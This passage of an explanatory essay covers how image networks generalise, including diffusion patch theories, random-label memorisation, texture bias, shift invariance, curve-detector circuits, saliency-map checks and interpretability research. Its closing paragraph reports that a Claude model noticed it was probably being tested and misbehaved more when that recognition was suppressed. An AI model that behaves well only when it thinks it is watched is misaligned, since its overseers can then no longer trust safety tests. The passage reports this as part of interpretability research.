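The theory also explains some of the mistakes that image generators make. Diffusion models are known for drawing people with too many fingers, and the networks trained on clothing produced trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes. Given the same starting noise, the formula often produced the same mistakes. In the late steps the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether one region turns into a trouser leg can't depend on how many legs are forming elsewhere.

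For the U-Net trained on faces, the formula works better without equivariance, when patches have to stay in their original positions. The eyes and mouth are always in about the same place in these pictures, and the U-Net's wide field of view lets it locate each pixel from the picture's borders. The ResNet's field of view is too narrow for that, and its faces are less orderly.

The match is much weaker for a U-Net with attention layers, which work across the whole picture, as in a vision transformer. The median r² was 0.77, although the formula did better than the ideal denoiser for 95 of the 100 pictures. Kamb and Ganguli reused the patch sizes from the ResNet, so fitting them separately for the U-Net might have given a higher score. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to turn the formula's patch mosaic into a recognisable object on a smoother background. Many current generators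 have attention layers, so the close match with purely convolutional networks doesn't carry over to them.

### Does the locality come from the network or the pictures?

A U-Net could use the whole picture at every step, yet Kamb and Ganguli's U-Nets relied on small patches in the late steps. Transformers also generate new pictures, even though their layers aren't local. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, which describes a similar patch method developed at about the same time, reports that models with different architectures tend to produce similar images if they are trained on the same data. We wouldn't expect that if the architecture were the main cause.

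Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the training images cause the locality. They study a network's sensitivity field, which shows how much one output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. For a purely local network, the field is a small spot around that output pixel.

Their argument starts from a simplifying assumption, that the sensitivity field is the same for every noisy picture. The denoiser is then linear, which means that each output pixel is a fixed weighted sum of the input pixels. Mathematicians have long known the best linear denoiser. It is called the Wiener filter, after the same Norbert Wiener who gave "black box" its technical meaning. It splits a picture into patterns that vary independently across the training set and keeps the fraction

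λ² / (λ² + σ²)

of each, where λ² is the pattern's variance in the training pictures and σ² is the variance of the noise. Strong patterns pass through almost unchanged, while weak ones that the noise has drowned out nearly disappear.

An example with two pixels shows how this produces locality. Suppose each pixel has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the training set.

| Correlation between the pixels | Noise variance | Multiplier for the pixel itself | Multiplier for the other pixel |
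|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (close neighbours) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 (close neighbours) | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 (far apart) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

When there is a lot of noise, a close neighbour is nearly as useful as the pixel itself, and a distant pixel is almost useless. With little noise, even the neighbour hardly matters. The filter is therefore local, and its field shrinks as the noise falls, although nothing in it is convolutional. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure this shrinking from trained networks.

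Applying the filter at every step also gives a formula for calculating the final picture directly from the starting noise. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* explains that the amount of each pattern in the final picture depends on the amount in the starting noise, multiplied by an amplification factor.

### Changing the pictures and keeping the network

Lukoianov and colleagues compared a U-Net with a diffusion transformer, both trained on CIFAR-10. Their sensitivity fields were similar at each noise level, and both fields resembled that of the Wiener filter. In a U-Net trained on centred faces, the field depended on the pixel's position and followed the correlations between facial features, such as the two eyes.

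In their best test, they added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 training picture, always in the same place but in a random colour. The colours average out over the whole collection, but all the pixels in the W shift together within any one picture, so pixels at opposite ends of the letter become correlated. They then trained a convolutional U-Net from scratch on these pictures. Its sensitivity field took on the shape of a W at noise levels that didn't drown out the added pattern.

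The same U-Net architecture gave a compact field with ordinary photographs and a W-shaped one with altered photographs, which is strong evidence that a U-Net's wiring doesn't fix its locality. The result fits Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments, in which fully connected networks developed local filters when the images had suitable statistics.

Lukoianov and colleagues then replaced the square patches in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with whichever pixels the Wiener filter relies on most. They also dropped equivariance, because including it didn't help. They compared each formula's pictures with those of a trained U-Net without attention. A negative r² in this table means that a prediction is worse than a uniform picture of the right average brightness.

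| Method | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net from a different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The new formula did best on all three collections. It doesn't need patch sizes measured from a trained network, but its score depends on a threshold that decides which pixels count, and the researchers still had to choose that threshold. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, different thresholds gave scores from 0.40 to 0.77. For digits, the researchers used a lower threshold than for the other two collections, and it was the one that scored highest on digits.

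Kamb and Ganguli's formula scores 0.30 on CIFAR-10 in this table but 0.90 for a U-Net in their own paper. Some of the difference probably comes from the networks. Kamb and Ganguli left out normalisation layers, which can carry information across the whole picture, and supplied the category of each CIFAR-10 picture. The two papers also used different numbers of steps and may define r² differently, since the ideal denoiser scores 0.41 in one and −0.55 in the other. Comparing scores from different papers therefore can't show which formula is better.

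### What could separate the two accounts

The statistics of the pictures can't be the whole explanation either, because the ideal denoiser also depends only on the training pictures, and it copies them. Something else has to keep a real network from reaching that solution. Lukoianov and colleagues assume that the sensitivity field stays the same for every noisy picture, and in their argument this assumption rules out copying. A network that roughly behaves this way has an inductive bias, though a more general one than convolution.

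The accounts differ most clearly when the architecture and the training pictures would lead to different outputs. When a U-Net trains on pictures with a hidden W, its output follows the pictures. When a ResNet with a 17-pixel field trains on faces, its output follows the architecture, because features outside that field cannot affect a pixel within a single step. The two results are compatible if the architecture limits how far information can travel and the pictures determine how much of that range the network uses. A U-Net's range is so wide that the pictures determine nearly everything about its output, while a small ResNet's range is narrow enough to restrict what it produces.

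A more direct test would be to train a small ResNet, a U-Net and a transformer on the same W pictures and see which formula best predicts each network's output. If architecture matters mainly by limiting what a network can do, the ResNet's output should follow a patch formula, while the output of the other two should follow the correlations.

Whether a local denoiser can work may also depend on the images. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) divides generation into an early and a late phase, separated by a narrow transition in which local denoisers must fail. Experiments on MNIST located this transition. To handle it, a generator needs information from distant parts of the image, even if it works locally the rest of the time.

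### Tests and extensions from 2026

*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) puts the rival formulas into one framework. In each formula, a program compares certain pixels of the noisy picture with a set of source pictures, then uses the matches to fill in certain output pixels. The formulas differ only in which pixels and source pictures they use. Niedoba and colleagues rebuilt all the formulas and compared the resulting pictures with those of the same trained network, using 1,000 samples of starting noise. The second column gives the mean squared error multiplied by 100, so lower is better, and the other columns give r².

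| Method | CIFAR-10, r² | CIFAR-10, error | Human faces, r² | Animal faces, r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 5.45 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, locality only | 0.58 | 7.17 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, both constraints | 0.66 | 6.10 | – | – |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 4.32 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Niedoba and colleagues, fitted version | 0.76 | 3.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
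| A different trained network | 0.93 | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

No formula is clearly best. The one by Lukoianov and colleagues, based on picture statistics, predicts better than both of Kamb and Ganguli's on CIFAR-10. Its r² is lower than that of their locality-only version on human faces and much lower on animal faces, though its error on human faces is smaller. On CIFAR-10, the plain Wiener filter has a higher r² than any of the earlier patch formulas, but its error is larger than that of Lukoianov and colleagues' formula, and its pictures are oversaturated.

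The fitted version gives pixels gradual weights instead of either including or excluding each one. Niedoba and colleagues adjusted these weights to imitate a trained network and added generated pictures to the source pictures. The fitted version's score was still far from that of a second trained network, and its pictures lacked overall coherence. The formulas are also much slower than the networks they imitate.

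In another experiment, which bears on weight sharing, they added pictures to the source pictures for an earlier patch formula. Shifted copies of the training pictures, which imitate equivariance, improved the formula's predictions at low noise but not consistently at higher noise. Mirror images and newly generated pictures helped at every noise level tested. Equivariance is therefore less useful for predicting these larger networks, which have attention layers, than for predicting Kamb and Ganguli's purely convolutional ones.

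In *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, Neogi and Iqbal (2026) assume locality and equivariance and work out what else follows. They use a method from physics to expand the network's update rule into a series of terms, and keep those that matter over long distances. Early in generation, the result is close to the equation for heat spreading through a material. The details of the training pictures affect this equation through only a few numbers. It predicts how fast distant pixels come to carry information about each other, and small trained networks matched the prediction on grids of black and white pixels and on MNIST. This success can't show where locality comes from, because the theory assumes it.

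### The pictures inside the formula

All of these predictions need the training pictures, or at least their statistics. If the faces are replaced with digits, Kamb and Ganguli's formula produces digits, and only the patch sizes change. If the only training pictures are a black one and a white one, the final picture can't contain any grey pixels. The architecture explains how a network can combine pieces of different pictures, but the pieces come from the data.

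Networks trained on a set of images to restore damaged pictures seem to work in a similar way. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) derives the best possible restoration under the same two constraints, and the result is again a patchwork of training patches. The formula resembles non-local means, an older method that cleans up a patch by averaging similar ones from the same picture, except that the similar patches come from the training set. The deep image prior, by contrast, uses only the damaged photograph.

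## What training adds to a fixed architecture

To find out what a recogniser gets from its training data, researchers keep the architecture fixed and change the images or the labels. They have also examined trained weights directly, which in a few cases has shown what the network learned.

### Memorising random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a random label from the ten categories, then trained standard networks on them. A photograph of a frog might be labelled a truck. Because no rule connected the pictures to the labels, a network could only get the training labels right by memorising them.

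| Network | Weights (millions) | True labels: training images | True labels: new images | Random labels: training images | Random labels: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, convolutional | 1.65 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet, convolutional | 1.39 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The convolutional networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer than with true labels. A larger network, Inception v3, learned 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. On new photographs it was right 0.11% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed among ImageNet's thousand categories.

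These results show that locality and weight sharing do not prevent a network from memorising, so they do not guarantee that whatever it learns is a real pattern. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, a network that could represent only simple patterns would have failed to fit the random training labels. The rule of thumb from LeCun and colleagues relates the gap between training and test error to a network's capacity and the number of examples. Both were the same in the two Inception runs, yet the gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones.

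Memorising takes surprisingly little machinery. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can give any chosen outputs for n different images of d numbers each. The network first boils each image down to a single score, and each hidden unit then responds only to scores above its own threshold. Suppose three images have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the outputs should be 1, 0 and 1. With thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, this formula works:

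output = 2 · max(0, x − 0.5) − 6 · max(0, x − 1.5) + 10 · max(0, x − 2.5)

The first multiplier makes the output for the first image correct, the second does the same for the second image without changing the output for the first, and so on. For the CIFAR-10 images, which the researchers cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, this takes about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as any network in the table has.

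The architecture still matters a great deal when the labels are true. Inception was 33 percentage points more accurate than the fully connected network on new images, with slightly fewer weights. Inception also has more layers and a normalisation step, so not all of that lead comes from convolution. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier directly to the pixels, and it misclassified 46% of new CIFAR-10 images. When they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters, the error fell to 17%.

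A convolutional network's structure makes training more likely to find a solution that works on new images, but training can still find one that doesn't. Success also requires labels that are related to what the images show, and something that makes training learn the pattern rather than memorise the examples when both would fit the data.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks without the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights and random cropping of the training images. On CIFAR-10, Inception's accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet it fell from 77.8% to 59.8%, a substantial loss but still far above guessing. The safeguards help, but they can't be the main reason the networks work on new images.

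### How far Wilson's reply goes

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) replies that such measures had existed for decades and that other kinds of model behave the same way.

Wilson gives the example of a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, fitted with a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the smallest penalty is a straight line. If the data are pure noise, the fitted polynomial uses the high powers to pass through every point. The same model can therefore memorise noise and still do well on real patterns, and polynomials are not considered mysterious. Wilson uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference for simple solutions when they fit, in a model that can represent almost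 anything. He contrasts this with hard restrictions, and his standard example of those is convolutional networks.

His formal measure is how far a trained network can be compressed. In one version, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new images ≤ error on training images + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training images and C is the number of bits needed to store the compressed network. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, a network that made no training errors and compressed to 4,000 bits would get at most about 17% of new images wrong. Random labels from ten categories carry about 3.3 bits each, or 166,000 bits for the whole set, and a network that reproduces them all can't be compressed much below that. The formula then gives a limit of over 100%, which guarantees nothing. It therefore distinguishes the network that compresses well from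 the one that memorized random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had said a good measure should. Wilson cites a 2022 result that used this approach to bound a network's error on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, even though it had millions of weights.

This answers the claim that learning theory can't explain the random-label experiment. It is less useful for explaining why a convolutional network does well on photographs, because the limit can only be calculated after training, when there is a network to compress, and it doesn't measure how much of the compressibility comes from locality and weight sharing. Wilson thinks that larger networks favour compressible solutions more strongly, but he calls the reason an open question. He also lists learning useful features among the things that really set neural networks apart, and says it isn't entirely clear why they are so efficient at it.

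Wilson reports evidence about where the preference for simple solutions comes from. In some experiments, researchers kept drawing random weights until a network happened to fit its training data. These networks did about as well on new data as networks trained in the normal way. This suggests that weight settings that fit the training data and also work on new data are far more common than settings that fit only the training data. If so, the architecture determines how common each kind of solution is, as well as which solutions are possible.

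### Texture or shape

Even when the labels are correct, the training pictures determine which pattern a network learns. A network could recognise a cat by its outline or its fur, for example.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and networks rely more on shape or texture to classify images. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and networks sorted these images into 16 categories. The people saw each image for 0.3 seconds, and their instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The percentages below leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

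| Who or what sorted the images | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 81% | 19% |

All of these networks are convolutional, and the first four were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For the last row, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of nearly 80,000. The outlines mostly survived, but the texture no longer indicated the category. When trained on these pictures instead of the ordinary photographs, the same architecture chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%.

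A network has little need to learn shapes to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines. Its five best guesses included the correct category for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of the repainted ones. Texture was a shortcut that happened to work on the ordinary photographs, like the roadside grass in Pomerleau's steering experiment.

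Relying on shape also had practical benefits. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures, then briefly on ordinary ones alone, classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard version. The network trained only on repainted pictures was more accurate than the standard version on images with noise, low contrast and every other distortion tested except blurring, although its training pictures had none of these distortions.

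The architecture also has some influence. Trained on the same photographs, the four networks chose the shape between 17% and 43% of the time. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) induces a preference for shape by altering the pooling layers. But the largest difference in the table comes from changing the training pictures, and ResNet-50's wiring is the same whether the network relies on fur or outlines.

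### Why weight sharing doesn't guarantee shift invariance

A convolutional network's answer can change when a picture moves by a single pixel, even though tolerance to shifts is the ability that people most often credit to the architecture. In the tests reported in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018), such a shift could change the answer up to 30% of the time, although people couldn't see any difference between the two versions.

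The size of the effect depended on how the picture was framed. When Azulay and Weiss moved a crop of a photograph by one pixel, the answers of three well-known networks changed for 5% to 14% of images. When they instead shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background, the same shift changed the answers for 11% to 29%.

Weight sharing makes a layer equivariant, so that its feature map shifts along with the picture. If every layer did this and the network then added up each final feature map, the sums would be the same wherever the object was, apart from effects at the borders. But most networks save computation by keeping only some of the positions, for instance every second one. This is called subsampling, and it can break the chain. The edge images from the first section show how:

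| Each row of the image | Feature map | Every second value | Sum | Every third value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 3 3 0 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 | 3 | 3 0 | 3 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 3 3 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 3 | 0 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 3 3 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 3 | 0 3 | 3 |

The edge produces a response two positions wide. Keeping every second value always includes one of those positions, but keeping every third value can miss both and lose the edge. The sampling theorem, from signal processing, gives the spacing needed to preserve detail of a given fineness, but convolutional networks are usually built without regard to it.

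The losses accumulate over many layers. In one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, the deepest layers keep one position in 60 in each direction. Exact invariance is then guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels, or one shift in 3,600.

Engineers can reduce the problem by blurring each feature map before subsampling, which spreads out narrow responses so that subsampling is less likely to miss them. Blurring doesn't solve the problem completely because networks do more than add and multiply. They also set values below a threshold to zero. Azulay and Weiss give an example in which a blurred response is 0, 4, 4, 0 before a shift and 1, 6, 1, 0 after it. The sums are equal, but a unit that sets values below 5 to zero responds only after the shift. In their tests, networks with blurring still changed their answers about 15% of the time when the picture was shrunk and then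 moved.

Training on randomly shifted crops teaches a network to give the same answer when a picture shifts, which its architecture doesn't guarantee. But it does so mainly for pictures like those in the training set. Photographers tend to put a dog in the middle of the frame at a familiar size. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for such typical pictures, but it did nearly 30% of the time for unusual ones.

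Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested much larger shifts. They put small images at the left edge of a black canvas, trained a network to recognise them there, and then moved the same images all over the canvas. A VGG16 network that started from random weights recognised about 5% of handwritten letters in the new positions, when guessing would give 3.8%. One first trained on ImageNet recognised 84%. It had been trained on the letters only at the left edge, so it must have learned from photographs to recognise objects regardless of their position.

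The training images didn't have to be photographs. Networks that first trained on simple images, such as clothes or Japanese characters, placed all over the canvas usually recognised new kinds of object in new positions far better than chance. But each object had to appear all over the canvas. When Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and showed only two letters in each, the network didn't learn to ignore position, even though the letters together covered every position.

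Biscione and Bowers measured how similar a network's internal responses were to the same object in different places, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than its responses to two different objects. Networks with random weights nearly always scored below 0.2. After training on objects all over the canvas, they averaged 0.83 for kinds of object they had never seen. Further training with objects in only one place lowered the score, because it overwrote some of the weights involved.

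These results don't necessarily contradict those of Azulay and Weiss, who found that learned invariance hardly extends beyond familiar kinds of picture, because the two teams measured different things. A network can recognise most letters anywhere on a plain background and still classify a cluttered photograph differently when the photograph shifts by one pixel. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still handle small, realistic changes of this kind poorly.

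A better choice of architecture can provide invariance without learning. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10, and it was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as the ordinary version, but leaving out subsampling takes too much computation for large images. Biscione and Bowers found that averaging each final feature map over all positions raised VGG16's accuracy at new positions to 98% without training on ImageNet. However, ResNet-50 has the same averaging step and still did badly. Conversely, Wilson cites a 2023 finding that vision transformers can be more equivariant than convolutional networks after training, although they have much less equivariance built in.

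### Ten curve detectors

All these experiments treat the network as Wiener's kind of black box. From about 2018, researchers then at OpenAI tried to interpret the weights of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They called the small groups of connected units they studied "circuits".

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is devoted to ten units in one of the network's early layers. Each unit is a filter that the network applies at every position. All ten respond to curved lines, each at a different angle, and together they cover nearly every angle. The network was trained only to name the objects in photographs, and it developed the curve detectors during that training.

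The researchers checked one of the ten, number 379, in several ways. They adjusted the pixels of an image to make the unit respond as strongly as possible, and got a curve every time. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 pieces of photographs by hand without seeing the unit's responses, and the strongest responses came from curves at the right angle. Drawn curves, whose angle and radius the researchers could set exactly, produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above average. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference.

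Weak responses were harder to explain. The unit responds at about 11% of positions, mostly weakly, and many of those patches contained no curve that Cammarata could see. Clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's activity when responses are weighted by strength. The team thinks much of the rest comes from faint curves he missed, which is plausible because tracing the responses back often revealed one. The detector is also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve can alter the response by several standard deviations.

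Reading the weights is straightforward for a single unit. Before it sets negative values to zero, its output is just a weighted sum, so each term shows how much one unit in the layer below contributed. Here is a simplified detector with invented numbers:

| Unit in the layer below | Weight | Response to the right curve | Contribution | Response to the opposite curve | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
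| Curve at the same angle | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Straight line along the curve | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Curve at the opposite angle | −4 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −16 |
| Constant (bias) | | | −5 | | −5 |
| Total | | | 5 | | −16 |

The detector responds to the first curve with 5 and to the second with 0, since −16 is negative. A person can see that this happens because earlier curve units at the same angle raise the total and those at the opposite angle lower it. The real detector has many more inputs, spread over several positions, and understanding them requires repeating this analysis on the layer below. In InceptionV1, the chain runs from simple edges through lines and small curves to the ten curve detectors.

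The chain also shows what came from the architecture and what came from training. Weight sharing automatically applies each detector at every position but not at every angle, so the network had to learn separate detectors for curves that differ only by a rotation.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group tested its explanation of curve detectors by building them from scratch. Chris Olah used a short program to set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, following the principles the team had found instead of copying the trained values. On drawn curves of many angles and radii, the handwritten detectors responded much as the learned ones did. They worked less well with colours and textures, which the trained network had also learned to handle.

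The match between the handwritten units and the trained ones on drawn curves is unusually strong evidence that people understood a piece of a trained network, because someone with a wrong idea of the method would have built something that didn't work. The evidence is stronger for the main idea of the circuit than for its details, and it doesn't show how well the rest of the network could use the handwritten units on photographs.

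Other parts of InceptionV1 were less predictable. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units that respond to boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas. The researchers hadn't expected to find these units, though they may seem obvious in hindsight, since a sharp object in front of a blurred background has such a boundary. Many other units respond to several unrelated things, which makes a single label misleading.

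Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied the same network with a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a smaller model trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of many possible features, with only a few active at a time. It split some of the mixed units into parts with clearer meanings and found more curve detectors, at angles the original ten did not cover. The network had apparently spread these detectors across several units, so examining one unit at a time would not have revealed them.

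Cammarata and colleagues expected the ten units to take a week, but they took months. The group says the basics of a family of units are often clear at a glance, so other families needn't take as long. But InceptionV1 is small and old by current standards, and its curve detectors are among its simplest parts.

### Explanations that survive scrambled weights

Many people want a quicker explanation, such as a picture showing which parts of a photograph led to the network's answer. Many programs make these pictures, called saliency maps. A basic one calculates how much the score for the chosen category would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backprop does a similar calculation but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisper pictures.

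In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights in the last layer of a trained Inception v3 with random values and drew the maps again. They then did the same to each earlier layer in turn until no trained weights remained. A map that explains the network's decision should change drastically, because the network can no longer recognise anything.

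The basic maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions of the picture. But the maps from Guided Backprop, alone or combined with GradCAM, barely changed. In one example, the map still clearly outlined a small bird after all the weights had become random.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues used random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had. They trained one network on true labels and another on shuffled ones, then compared the networks' maps for the same images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for the network that had only memorised shuffled labels. They point out that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses, it can't be about the diagnosis.

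The outlines in the maps came from the picture and the architecture. In a network with one random 3-by-3 filter, the calculated importance of a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. Across an evenly lit area, the same units are active everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern changes, and the map shows a line. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps. A doctor or engineer who saw a neat outline of the right object could easily have mistaken it for evidence of what the network had learned.

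Two other methods, which multiply each pixel's calculated importance by its brightness or do something similar, can fail more subtly. With random weights, their maps still looked like the bird, but the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to that in the original maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and a bad one will both highlight it. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object for each network. So its maps can reflect the learned weights, but its maps of single objects can look convincing even when they don't.

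Researchers still use the original test on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer designed to be easier to interpret. The model's maps changed a great deal when its weights were randomized. Passing this test is necessary, but it doesn't prove that a map gives the right reason for an answer.

### How much people can read in 2025 and 2026

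Most current work on interpreting neural networks concerns large language models, which are also transformers but work on text. Their architecture explains even less of what they can do than a convolutional network's does, since nothing in it is specific to grammar, chemistry or the capitals of American states. All of that information is in the weights, which often number in the hundreds of billions.

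In late 2025, the AI company Anthropic introduced its own research on the subject by saying of these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Knight made much the same claim in 2017, but Anthropic trains such models, and the word "internally" makes its statement more accurate.

Researchers can read some of what is in the weights. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas that led to features for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. As with the curve detectors, the researchers tested their interpretation by intervening in the network, which gives much better evidence than a plausible picture.

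The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only part of the computation, and working through a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours. A complete explanation of one answer would still fall far short of explaining the model, which can answer an unlimited number of questions.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems the field has yet to solve. Researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write it, so the laboratories themselves treat interpreting trained networks as unfinished work.

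Some newer methods use language models to interpret a network's internal activity. In December 2025, Anthropic described "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions in plain language about their own internal activity. By May 2026, it had also published work on "natural language autoencoders", which are meant to turn that activity into text. Methods like these could cover far more of a network than people working by hand. But a fluent description can mislead just as a neat outline of a bird can, so these methods need tests like Adebayo's, which check that the descriptions change when the network does.

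Other researchers have stopped aiming for a complete account. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why his team now chooses problems where it can measure whether looking inside a model helps. He begins with Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Without knowing what most of the model's weights do, Anthropic's researchers found internal activity associated with that recognition and suppressed it, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often.
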